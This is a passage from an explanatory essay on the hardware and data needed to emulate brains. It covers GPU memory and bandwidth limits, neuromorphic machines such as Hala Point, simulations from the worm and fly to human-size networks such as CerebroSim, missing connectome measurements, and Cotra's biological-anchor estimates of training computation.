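If the program updates every synapse once a millisecond, it makes 10¹⁷ updates a second. Each update takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the program needs 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which 100 chips can supply. Holding the weights takes about 520 chips. But the program also has to read all 100 terabytes of weights a thousand times a second, and reading 100,000 terabytes a second takes the combined bandwidth of 12,500 chips. Each of those chips would hold only 8 gigabytes of weights, 4% of its memory capacity, and would use less than 1% of its arithmetic speed.

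If the program instead reads a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second, it reads 100 terabytes a second. Thirteen chips have enough bandwidth for that, and a tenth of one chip could do the arithmetic. Storing the data still takes 520 chips, so storage becomes the limit.

| Chips needed for | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 520 | 350 |
| Arithmetic, updating every synapse each millisecond | 100 | 50 |
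| Bandwidth, updating every synapse each millisecond | 12,500 | 5,200 |
| Bandwidth, reading each synapse once a second | 13 | 5 |

The result changes so much because a Blackwell chip takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory. A chip whose memory is full of weights can therefore use each one about 42 times a second, which is far too slow for updates every millisecond but much faster than spikes usually arrive.

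The example leaves out several demands on a real machine. As the previous section explained, recording where each synapse leads could raise the total to 225–520 terabytes. Learning adds traffic because the machine has to write changed weights back. A program reaches the full 8 terabytes a second only when it reads long runs of data, so it would have to store each neuron's outgoing synapses together.

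The neurons add more traffic than the synapses do. Reading and writing their 1.4 terabytes of working state a thousand times a second takes about 2,800 terabytes a second, the memory bandwidth of roughly 340 Blackwell chips. Storage is still the limit, but by a much smaller margin than the table suggests.

The most important omission is the interconnect. With 10¹⁴ synapses, each neuron has about 1,200 outgoing connections. If these led to random places on 520 chips, a typical spike would have to reach about 90% of them. If each spike took five bytes, enough to identify the neuron that fired, and each neuron fired once a second, each chip would receive about 0.4 terabytes a second from the others. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips, gives a Blackwell chip 0.9 terabytes a second in each direction, so the link would be full at a little over two spikes per neuron per second.

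Most connections in a real brain are local, so a good program would keep neighbouring neurons on the same chip and send much less data between chips. But Nvidia's standard racks join only 72 chips by NVLink. The network out of a Rubin rack gives each chip 0.45 terabytes a second in both directions combined, 15% of what NVLink provides inside the rack. Delay also matters, because every chip has to wait for spikes from the slowest one before moving on. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a paper about the next decade of AI hardware, lists delay, bandwidth and coordination as the dominant problems once a model runs on many chips.

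These calculations support Zanichelli and colleagues' view that memory capacity and interconnect are the main bottlenecks, but only if the program takes advantage of how rarely neurons spike.

### Reading weights once for many users

Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a language model can write text for a single user, because the chip has to read every weight the model uses for each new token.

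Gholami and colleagues measured the effect with two older language models of about the same size, BERT-Base and GPT-2. BERT-Base processes a whole passage at once, so the processor can use each weight for every token in the passage before fetching the next. GPT-2 writes one token at a time, so the processor has to fetch the weights again for each one. The two models performed about the same number of operations in total, but GPT-2 moved far more data and took much longer.

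Companies that serve language models reduce the problem by processing many users' requests together, called batching. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token. A Blackwell chip can perform about 250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If a weight takes one byte and each user requires two operations per weight, about 125 users are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

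Batching doesn't help with data that belongs to only one user. DeepSeek-V3's working state takes about 70 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 7 gigabytes, which the chip has to reread for each new token. A hundred such conversations would fill the memory of almost four Blackwell chips.

A brain-like machine could use batching too, by running many copies of the same network at once. With 125 copies, the machine that updates every synapse each millisecond would need the bandwidth of 100 chips per copy to read its weights, instead of 12,500. Each copy would still need its own neuron states, and all the copies would have to keep identical weights. If each copy learned from its own experience, as people do, their weights would diverge and one read could no longer serve them all. Language models avoid this because their weights usually stay fixed while people use them.

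### Using only part of the network

Another way to move less data is to use only part of the network at a time. In a "mixture of experts" model, a small part of the network chooses which other parts should process each token. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them per token. At four bits per weight, the computer reads 16 gigabytes per token instead of 500.

The machine still has to keep all 500 gigabytes in fast memory, because the next token may need any of them. The method therefore saves bandwidth and arithmetic but not storage, much like reading synapses only when spikes arrive. It also makes batching harder, because different users' tokens go to different parts of the network. Kimi K2.5 needs a batch about 30 times larger to use each weight for as many tokens as it would if every token used the whole network.

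Engineers can also move the memory closer to the arithmetic. Gholami and colleagues write that a model small enough to fit entirely on the processor could run orders of magnitude faster and use far less energy. Nvidia sells such a chip, the Groq 3, for use alongside Rubin. According to Hashrate Index, a trade blog, it has about 500 megabytes of memory on the processor and can read it at about 80 terabytes a second, so reading all of it takes about 6 millionths of a second. But storing 100 terabytes would take 200,000 of these chips, because memory on a processor takes up much more space per bit than separate memory chips do.

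### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips go further and copy the brain's arrangement. A typical one contains many small cores, each with its own memory for the neurons and synapses it handles. When a simulated neuron reaches its threshold, its core sends a short message that identifies the neuron. The cores that receive the message look up the affected synapses and add their weights to the voltages of the receiving neurons. A core that receives no messages has little to do, so it uses little power.

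Designs differ in how closely they follow biology. Intel's Loihi 2 has digital circuits built for spiking networks. SpiNNaker2, from the Dresden University of Technology and the University of Manchester, is more general. *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (Vogginger, 2025) describes a chip with 152 small ARM processors, extra circuits for neural networks, and a router that can send one spike to many destinations. The BrainScaleS-2 chip uses analogue circuits whose voltages behave like those of a neuron, but this approach is hard to scale. According to EBRAINS's *Scaling up BrainScaleS-2*, a fully equipped system of 24 chips will have about 12,000 neurons and 3 million synapses.

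Two of the largest neuromorphic machines are Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024, and Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University in China unveiled in 2025. The figures for Hala Point come from All About Industries, and those for Darwin Monkey come from insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025).

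| | Chips | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1,152 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 110 | up to 2,600 watts |
| Darwin Monkey | 960 | 2 billion | 100 billion | 50 | 2,000 watts |
| Human brain | | 86 billion | 100,000 to 1,000,000 billion | 1,200 to 12,000 | 20 watts |

Neuron counts are a poor guide to the size of these machines. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) announced a SpiNNaker2 machine with 35,000 chips, which Vogginger says can simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time, or about 140,000 per chip. BeBeez's *SpiNNcloud to deploy world’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer at Leipzig University* (2025) reports that a machine ordered by the university, with about 4,320 of the same chips, can simulate at least 10.5 billion neurons, or 2.4 million per chip. The number a chip can handle depends on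 how simple the neurons are and how many connections each has. By synapse count, Hala Point and Darwin Monkey are both about a thousandth the size of a human brain, even using the low estimate for the brain.

Hala Point shows how much a designer gains by keeping memory beside processing. eeNews Europe reports that the machine, which is the size of a microwave oven, has a total memory bandwidth of 16,000 terabytes a second, equal to that of 2,000 Blackwell chips. It can process 380 trillion synapses a second, so it could use each of its synapses about 3,000 times a second, compared with 42 times for a Blackwell chip whose memory is full. Hala Point can run its entire network 20 times faster than a brain would.

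Hala Point's drawback is that each chip holds relatively few synapses. Holding 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, with 900,000 chips in total and a maximum power of 2 megawatts. The 520 Blackwell chips in the earlier example would need about 0.9 megawatts, based on the 14.3 kilowatts that Nvidia lists for a server with eight of them. The Hala Points might still use less energy per second of simulated activity, since they could run faster than real time, but only if the connections between them were fast enough. Within a single Hala Point, the links between chips carry 5 terabytes a second in total, about 1/3,000 of its memory bandwidth.

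### Why neuromorphic chips have not displaced ordinary ones

So far people have used neuromorphic machines mainly for research and specialised jobs. Intel reports that Ericsson Research is using Loihi 2 to make telephone networks more efficient. According to Asia Business Outlook, Darwin Monkey has done logical reasoning, mathematics and content generation. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, July 2026) describes a Peking University chip that stores data and computes in the same array. The chip modelled brain structures up to 478 times faster than an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020.

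These results are strongest on the kind of work the chips suit. Hala Point's rated efficiency is 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. As eeNews Europe explains, that figure assumes that only one in ten possible connections exists, that neurons compute only when something happens, and that the machine handles inputs as they arrive instead of in batches. By SemiAnalysis's figures, a Blackwell chip performs about 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt on dense tables of numbers. A threefold advantage under favourable conditions is useful for a sensor that has to react to one signal at a time, but less attractive to a company with millions of users, which can fill large batches and keep ordinary chips busy.

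Capacity is a bigger obstacle for large language models. Hala Point has 128 billion synapses spread over 1,152 chips, which is about an eighth of the number of weights in Kimi K2.5. Three Blackwell chips could hold all of Kimi K2.5.

Spiking networks are also harder to train. The standard method calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's output. But a spiking neuron either fires or it doesn't, so a slight change usually makes no difference, and researchers have to substitute a smooth approximation. Ordinary chips also have a software advantage, because developers have been writing programs for Nvidia's CUDA system for nearly two decades.

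The neuromorphic industry remains small. SpiNNcloud, which sells SpiNNaker2 systems, changed its name to Sparxity in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M*, reports that the company has made 70,000 chips, installed 12 racks and found more than 30 customers. By comparison, one AI data centre that Nvidia is helping to build in Japan will have 27,500 Rubin chips.

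Some neuromorphic companies now offer their chips as additions to ordinary AI systems. Sparxity is designing chips that skip the unused parts of AI models, and aims to run very sparse models up to 44 times faster. BrainChip, which makes the Akida neuromorphic processor, has released software that sends light tasks to Akida and the rest to conventional processors (Lagonsin, 2026, *BrainChip links Akida processors with IBM Symphony*). If AI developers keep making models sparser, such chips could become more useful even if no one switches to spiking networks.

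### The brain's energy efficiency

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and most of the energy it uses for signalling goes to communication. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021) that computation in the cortex takes about 0.1 watts and long-distance communication about 3.5. They counted a neuron adding up its inputs as computation, and spikes and the release of neurotransmitter as communication. A different definition of computation would change the ratio, but sending signals would still take a lot of energy. Chip designers face a similar problem, because fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes much more energy than multiplying it.

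Whether the brain does arithmetic more energy-efficiently than a chip depends on which estimate of the brain's speed is right. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about 22 times as many as a Blackwell chip does with 16-bit numbers. At Byrnes's upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the brain is about twice as efficient as the chip. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, the chip is more efficient.

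The brain has a far larger advantage in storing and using its connections. Holding 100 terabytes of weights would take 520 Blackwell chips, which would draw about 46,000 times as much power as a brain. Updating every synapse each millisecond would take 12,500 chips, which would draw 22 megawatts, more than a million times the brain's power.

Builders can buy more power, so a machine with human abilities may not need the brain-like hardware that some people think it will. The brain had to run on food that an animal could find, but a data centre can draw megawatts as long as the grid can supply them. A Blackwell chip and its share of the server use about 1.8 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1,600 a year, which is little compared with the tens of thousands of dollars that such a chip sells for.

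The reply is convincing for a first machine, where the builder mainly wants it to work, but weaker for machines that have to compete with people for ordinary jobs. Electricity for the 520 chips would cost about $800,000 a year, not counting the chips, so one such machine would have to do the work of several well-paid people. A machine with far fewer weights, or one that shared its chips among many users, would avoid most of this cost.

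Energy matters most in robots that carry their own computers. A 2-kilowatt-hour battery could power a brain for 100 hours, but it could power a single Blackwell chip and its share of the server for just over an hour. A robot with a fast, reliable connection could run most of its computation in a data centre and keep a small processor on board for balance and reflexes.

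## Simulated brains from worm to human

Researchers have simulated networks ranging in size from a worm's nervous system to a human brain. No simulated worm behaves like a real one, even though any laptop is powerful enough to run the simulation, so better hardware alone would not be enough. Comparing simulations of different animals helps to show what else is missing at each size.

### A worm with 302 neurons

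The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long. In 1986 John White and colleagues published the worm's connectome, a map of the connections between its 302 neurons. They cut worms into thousands of thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each neuron by hand from one slice to the next. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the map cost about $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in total.

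Simulating a network this small takes almost no hardware. Storing all 91,000 possible connections between the neurons at one byte each would take 91 kilobytes, and updating them all every 0.1 milliseconds would take less than a billion operations a second. Dividing each neuron into 100 sections and running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in every section would take about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, which a laptop can still manage.

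OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal, including its muscles. Zanichelli and colleagues report that worm models with simulated bodies and wiring based on the connectome now reproduce specific behaviours. But nobody has built one that responds as a living worm would to situations its makers did not plan for. In *What are memories made of*, a survey of neuroscientists, the median estimate for when the first emulation of a worm would exist was around 2045, almost 60 years after White's map.

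### What the worm's wiring map leaves out

White's images show which neurons touch and how large each contact is, but not whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell, or how strongly. Knowing which chemical the synapse releases isn't always enough to tell whether it excites or inhibits. In worms, glutamate excites some cells and inhibits others, depending on their receptors.

The map also doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Most worm neurons do not fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and the amount of transmitter they release changes with it, so a modeller needs to know how release depends on voltage in each cell.

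Some signals, such as neuropeptides, bypass the wiring and act on any cell that has the right receptor. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate worm neurons one at a time while recording the responses of others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of a model based on the wiring, partly because some signals travelled outside the synapses.

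Worms also learn. A worm that has found food at 20°C later moves towards places at that temperature. White's map combines images of several worms, so it cannot contain what any one of them had learned.

Modellers could adjust a simulated worm's neurons until their activity matches recordings from a real worm, but this may not give them the missing numbers, because very different settings can produce the same activity. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach. They found that versions with quite different synapses and ion channels produced almost the same rhythm. Two such versions could still respond differently to a drug or a damaged synapse, so a model that matches one set of recordings may still be wrong.

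For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues argue that recording alone is often not enough, and that researchers must also switch chosen neurons on or off and measure the effects. They describe proposals to do this for every neuron in a small nervous system such as the worm's. Hardware that can run the resulting model has existed for decades.

### The fruit fly

Researchers finished mapping an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. The map contains about 140,000 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, according to Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*. At four bytes per synapse, the connections would fill about 220 megabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single GPU can now simulate a nervous system of this size.

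In the same year Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model based on this map, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron follows the same simple rule, in which its voltage leaks away over time, jumps when a spike arrives, and triggers a new spike when it reaches a threshold. The size of each jump is the number of synapses between the two cells multiplied by a single constant for the whole brain. Shiu and colleagues classed each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory according to its transmitter, which a separate program had predicted from the neuron's appearance in the images.

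When researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons in a simulated fly brain, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis to feed. The model also predicted which neurons in between were needed for the response, and experiments on living flies largely confirmed its predictions. The model did similarly well on a circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

This crude model works for 125,000 fly neurons, although nobody has managed to copy the worm's 302, partly because many fly neurons fire spikes. A simple threshold therefore describes them better than it describes a worm's neurons. The tests were also fairly easy, because they followed short pathways from a sense organ to a movement. The model's neurons are silent until something activates them, whereas many real neurons are always active. The model also leaves out neuropeptides and internal states such as hunger,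 which makes a real fly respond more strongly to sugar.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company where Shiu works, connected this brain model to a simulated body. In Eon's video, the virtual fly walks to food, stops to clean its antennae, and feeds. According to Eon, events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons in the model. The software then reads a small number of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and uses their activity to steer the fly, set its walking speed, or start grooming or feeding.

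Ready-made controllers then move the legs. In a living fly, circuits in the nerve cord handle much of this control, but the model does not include them. Eon also acknowledged that vision had little effect on the virtual fly's behavior, and that the brain model lacked learning and internal states. The company warned against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

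It is therefore hard to tell from the video how much of the behaviour comes from the connectome, since the controllers would produce realistic steps for almost any command to walk. A useful test would be to shuffle the brain's connections and see whether the fly still reaches the food. Running the simulation on faster chips would not settle the question or supply the missing nerve cord.

### Monkey and mouse cortex

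Hardware starts to matter when simulating brains at the scale of mammals, but how much it matters depends on the level of detail. Two recent simulations with roughly the same number of synapses needed very different machines.

The smaller machine ran a model of 32 vision-related areas of a macaque monkey's cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran it on 32 Nvidia V100 chips, one for each area, because a V100 does not have enough memory for two areas. The model treats each neuron as a point with no branches and includes only a square millimetre of each area. Simulating one second of activity took about 15 seconds.

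The other simulation ran on 145,728 nodes of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. In November 2025 a team from Japan's University of Electro-Communications, the Allen Institute in Seattle and other institutions reported this model of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The program calculated how electrical signals spread along each neuron's branches. GeekWire reports that one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called this impressive because such detailed simulations are often thousands of times slower than real time.

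Feng and colleagues report an estimated speed of 7.31 petaFLOP/s for the Fugaku program, less than 2% of the machine's rated speed. Simulating one second of activity took 32 seconds, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 2.6 × 10¹⁰ per neuron. At the same rate per neuron, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This happens to match the figure implied by the seven-layer networks that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate single neurons. It is also about 1,000 times the 2.198 exaFLOP/s that LineShine achieved in November 2026 as the world's fastest supercomputer (Ma, 2026, *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*).

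The Fugaku run does not show that an emulation has to include that much detail, but if it does, hardware is a serious obstacle to emulating a human brain. The team built the model from measurements of cell types and how often they connect, not from a map of the individual connections in any mouse's brain. Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the model as a way to study questions such as how seizures spread. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, called it "only the first step" in an announcement from the University of Electro-Communications (2025), and according to GeekWire, the team says a realistic simulation would need much more experimental data.

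### Human-size networks

Simulations that use simpler neurons have already reached the size of a human brain. In 2019 a group using Japan's K computer ran a model with 6.04 billion neurons, more than a third of the number in the human cortex. The group predicted in *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* that the supercomputers of the 2020s would be about 100 times more powerful and able to simulate a whole human brain.

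The prediction was right about network size. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues reported a simulation called the Digital Brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. That is about 560 synapses per neuron, less than half the lowest estimate for a real brain. Golosio and colleagues add that the program does not store individual synapses.

Lu and colleagues based the connections on brain scans and adjusted the model until its output resembled a resting person's scan. But each point in such a scan averages slow changes in blood flow around a huge number of neurons. Among millions of versions of a three-cell circuit, many produce the same rhythm, so a great many different networks of 86 billion neurons could presumably produce the same scan.

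In Germany, researchers at the Jülich Research Centre and their partners plan to simulate a network the size of the human cortex on the supercomputer JUPITER, this time storing every synapse. Golosio and colleagues projected that JUPITER could run such a network, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Tangermann wrote that the researchers had already shown this, but the largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. Its connections were random, and its neurons fired about eight times a second.

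To find out how much a larger machine could hold, they had four GPUs each build their share of a much bigger network as if the other GPUs were present. This tests whether the network fits in memory and how long it takes to build, but doesn't simulate neurons firing. They estimated that all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion synapses, about a tenth of the number in the human cortex. Each Leonardo GPU held 2.53 billion synapses in 64 gigabytes of memory. At that density, 100 trillion synapses would fill about 40,000 GPUs, so the plan depends on JUPITER's newer chips having more memory.

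CerebroSim, the program that Feng and colleagues ran on LineShine in 2026, is the largest of these simulations by number of synapses. They divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to estimate how much grey matter each one contains. They gave the cortex 16 billion neurons and the rest of the brain 70 billion. They used a second type of scan, which follows the movement of water along bundles of axons, to set the share of each block's outgoing connections that goes to each other block. Within those shares, the program chose the connections at random. A block of cortex contains nearly 900,000 neurons, so the scans don't show which neuron connects to which.

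The core of the simulation took about 2,900 seconds of computing. Feng and colleagues do not state how much brain activity this covered, so the reader cannot calculate how much slower than a brain the program ran. Speed matters for studying learning, which can take months. At the speed of the mouse simulation on Fugaku, simulating a month of brain activity would take more than two and a half years.

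CerebroSim's speed of 24.4 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of the peak, is typical of programs that spend most of their time fetching scattered data. Ma reports that LineShine reached only 22 petaFLOP/s on a standard test of that kind of work.

Communication between nodes was also a problem. The average message was only 357 bytes, while the links need packets of several kilobytes to reach full speed. Sending the messages one by one would use about 4% of a link's capacity, so Feng and colleagues bundled messages going the same way. Because signals take time to travel along a real axon, the program can also hold a spike that is due 70 steps later until the network has room for it. These changes increased overall performance by 59% to 262% compared with standard communication software.

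| Simulation | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Individual connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain (Shiu and colleagues) | One ordinary computer | Over 125,000 | 50 million | Measured in a fly |
| Monkey visual cortex (Golosio and colleagues) | 32 GPUs | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Random, in measured proportions |
| Mouse cortex | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | 9 million | 26 billion | Random, in measured proportions |
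| Test network (Golosio and colleagues) | 1,024 GPUs | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Random |
| Digital Brain (Lu and colleagues) | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Random, guided by scans |
| CerebroSim (Feng and colleagues) | 18,432 LineShine nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Random, guided by scans |

Of the simulations in the table, only the fly's uses connections traced from cell to cell. None of the human-size networks has learned anything or can hold a conversation, plan or solve a problem. Feng and colleagues present the spikes of 5,638 neurons as evidence that the CerebroSim network behaves like a brain. The neurons fire steadily in a normal version and more irregularly in a version meant to represent epilepsy. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that the output of such simulations does not appear to match brain scans. Tangermann reports that Thomas Nowotny, who develops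 simulation software at the University of Sussex, told New Scientist that people can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain". Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich team, argues that size is still worth pursuing because large networks can do things that small ones cannot.

### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

When a simulated neuron fires, CerebroSim recalculates its synapses with a random number generator. The program computes the generator's seed, or starting number, from the neuron's identity, the group of connections involved and a number chosen for the whole run. The generator's output determines which neurons receive the spike, how strong each synapse is and how long the signal takes to arrive. The program applies the spike's effects and then discards the recalculated synapses. It only has to store a short description of each group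 of connections and an index showing which neurons have targets on which part of the machine.

Regenerating synapses takes a lot of extra arithmetic, but the arithmetic units were idle most of the time anyway, and Feng and colleagues found that the effect on running time was negligible.

The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had used the same idea in 2005, with far less equipment. He simulated 100 billion neurons and almost 1,000 trillion synapses on 27 ordinary processors. One second of activity took 50 days, more than 4 million times longer than in a brain. Izhikevich did not think simulating one second contributed much to neuroscience, but he learned what a network of that size would require. In 2021 James Knight and Nowotny applied the method to graphics chips (GPUs) and ran the monkey cortex model on a single one. Golosio and colleagues, who store every synapse, used 32 GPUs for their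 main tests and needed at least eight when they used newer ones.

Random, fixed synapses like these contain almost no information. In CerebroSim, the scans supply at most one number for each pair of blocks, so about 20,000 blocks need at most 400 million numbers, or 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. Everything else about the wiring comes from the random number generator and a few general settings. A full list of a brain's synapses, with their strengths and targets, would take about 520 terabytes, more than 300,000 times as much.

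A simulation of a particular person's brain would have to store the synapses that learning never changed as well as those it did, because both would have to match that person's own. A simulation that did not copy a real brain could store only the changed synapses and regenerate the rest, if learning had changed only a small share of them.

LineShine may already have enough memory to store every synapse in a human brain, if the brain has 100 trillion of them, the low end of the range. Its 18,432 nodes have about 10,600 terabytes in total, or 106 bytes per synapse. An earlier simulator used 25 to 32 bytes per synapse. A brain with 1,000 trillion synapses would not fit. Most of LineShine's memory is the slower kind, so a program that stored every synapse would probably run more slowly. The learned connections would also have to be known before they could be stored, and nobody knows them yet.

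### The missing measurements

Zanichelli and colleagues argue that lack of data limits brain models more fundamentally than the hardware bottlenecks of memory and interconnect. The simulations largely support this view. Engineers have found ways around both bottlenecks, at least for random networks, but engineering can't replace the missing data on how a real brain is connected.

Mapping neurons has become much cheaper since 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing a neuron at roughly $100 in recent projects on larval zebrafish, less than a hundredth of the cost per neuron for the worm. At that rate, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of larval zebrafish. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* concludes that mapping a mouse brain is becoming feasible,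 but that mapping a human brain is further off.

Software traces neurons through the images, and much of the difficulty is in correcting its mistakes by hand. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that proofreading a whole human brain at that rate would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people working 2,000 hours each. The essay adds that better AI is quickly reducing this bottleneck, so future proofreading should take less time than this estimate.

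Even with a perfect map, researchers could not yet reliably work out how a neuron behaves from its shape and connections, a problem that worm researchers have had since 1986. Electron microscope images also contain little information about which receptors and ion channels a cell has. Researchers can label some of these molecules with expansion microscopy, a newer method that swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses.

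Recordings of activity could fill some of the gaps, but they cover only part of most brains. Researchers can now follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, using a dye or protein that lights up as calcium enters the cells. That signal is too slow to separate individual spikes. Methods fast enough to detect spikes reach tens of thousands of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues write that nobody has yet recorded single spikes at once from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

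The most useful data would combine a recording of neural activity and a wiring map from the same animal, so that modellers could check whether the connections explain the activity. Such data are very rare. In the best-known example from a mammal, a large collaboration recorded about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, a tiny part of its brain, and then mapped the tissue. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says many people had long thought this impossible.

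Larval zebrafish may be the first animals for which researchers get both activity and wiring data for nearly the whole brain. The larvae are transparent, so a microscope can follow almost all their neurons while they are alive, though it records calcium rather than individual spikes. Several groups have also imaged whole zebrafish brains in enough detail to trace the synapses, and are now proofreading the results. A standard test for models of this animal is to predict its future brain activity from past activity and wiring.

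Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, young zebrafish and flies, collecting data on everything that might matter and finding out which details a model can leave out. The answer would also settle much of the argument about hardware. If simple neurons with the right connections are enough, supercomputers like LineShine may already be large enough for a human brain, though perhaps too slow. If a model must include every branch of every neuron, as the Fugaku model does, the machines are about a thousand times too slow even at their rated speed, and far slower than needed at the speeds such programs actually reach.

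### Projected dates

In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (2025), Igarashi extrapolated trends in supercomputers, cell-type classification, connectomics and large-scale recording. He estimated that a cell-level simulation of a whole mouse brain could be possible around 2034 and one of a marmoset, a small monkey, around 2044, and he expected a human simulation later than that. He wrote that nobody had simulated a whole human brain by 2024 because both computing power and measurements were insufficient.

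The Digital Brain and CerebroSim have 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, but match its structure only loosely. They therefore don't conflict with Igarashi's dates, which also depend on having the biological measurements to fill in the model.

The neuroscientists surveyed in *What are memories made of* gave later dates because they were asked about emulation, a harder target. Their median estimate was around 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. They were very unsure about the human date, giving a median 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance only by 2200. The survey offered no choices between 2095 and 2125, so the human estimate is less precise than it looks.

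Igarashi's method assumes that past trends continue, and both sets of dates could be too late if AI greatly speeds up neuron tracing or experiment design. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff could also bring faster progress. Asimov Press argues that success within a lifetime would require organising the work on an industrial scale instead of leaving it to separate university laboratories. Even then, some experiments would have to run at the speed of living animals, since measuring how a mouse's synapses change over a month of learning takes a month.

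## The cost of acquiring what a brain has learned

LineShine may have enough memory to store a value for every synapse in a human brain, but nobody can read those values from a living person. A builder would have to train a network instead.

### Training and running

A computer running a language model performs about two operations per weight for every token. To train the model, it does the same calculation to predict the next token, then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight. Training on one token therefore takes only about three times as much computation as writing one. The total is large because the model trains on so many tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The same computation would have been enough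 to write 900 billion tokens.

The developer pays for training only once, because copies of the finished weights can run on any number of machines. People cannot copy what one brain has learned into another, so every child has to learn to read from the beginning. Running a popular model can easily cost more than training it. At 2.5 billion tokens a day, GPT-3's running costs would overtake its training costs within a year.

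### A lifetime of computation

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra made a simple estimate of how much computation a brain performs as it learns from birth to peak productivity. If that takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is proportional to the estimate of the brain's speed, so Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

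A machine as fast as a brain, and as good at learning, would need the same 32 years. To finish in three months, it would have to be about 130 times faster, which is within reach of a modest data centre. A thousand Blackwell chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about six days at full speed, or in about two weeks at 40% of full speed, which is more realistic for training.

### Cotra's biological anchors

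Cotra asked when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, which she associated with a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She compared several biological quantities, which she called anchors, that might indicate how much computation the training would take.

| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ |
| One human lifetime, with Cotra's adjustment | 10²⁷ |
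| Brain-sized network, almost immediate feedback | 10³¹ |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after a year or more | 10³⁸ |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by a thousand because AI systems learned so inefficiently, though she called the factor somewhat arbitrary. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. She also thought babies might be born with useful assumptions, such as what a face looks like, that a machine would need extra computation to learn.

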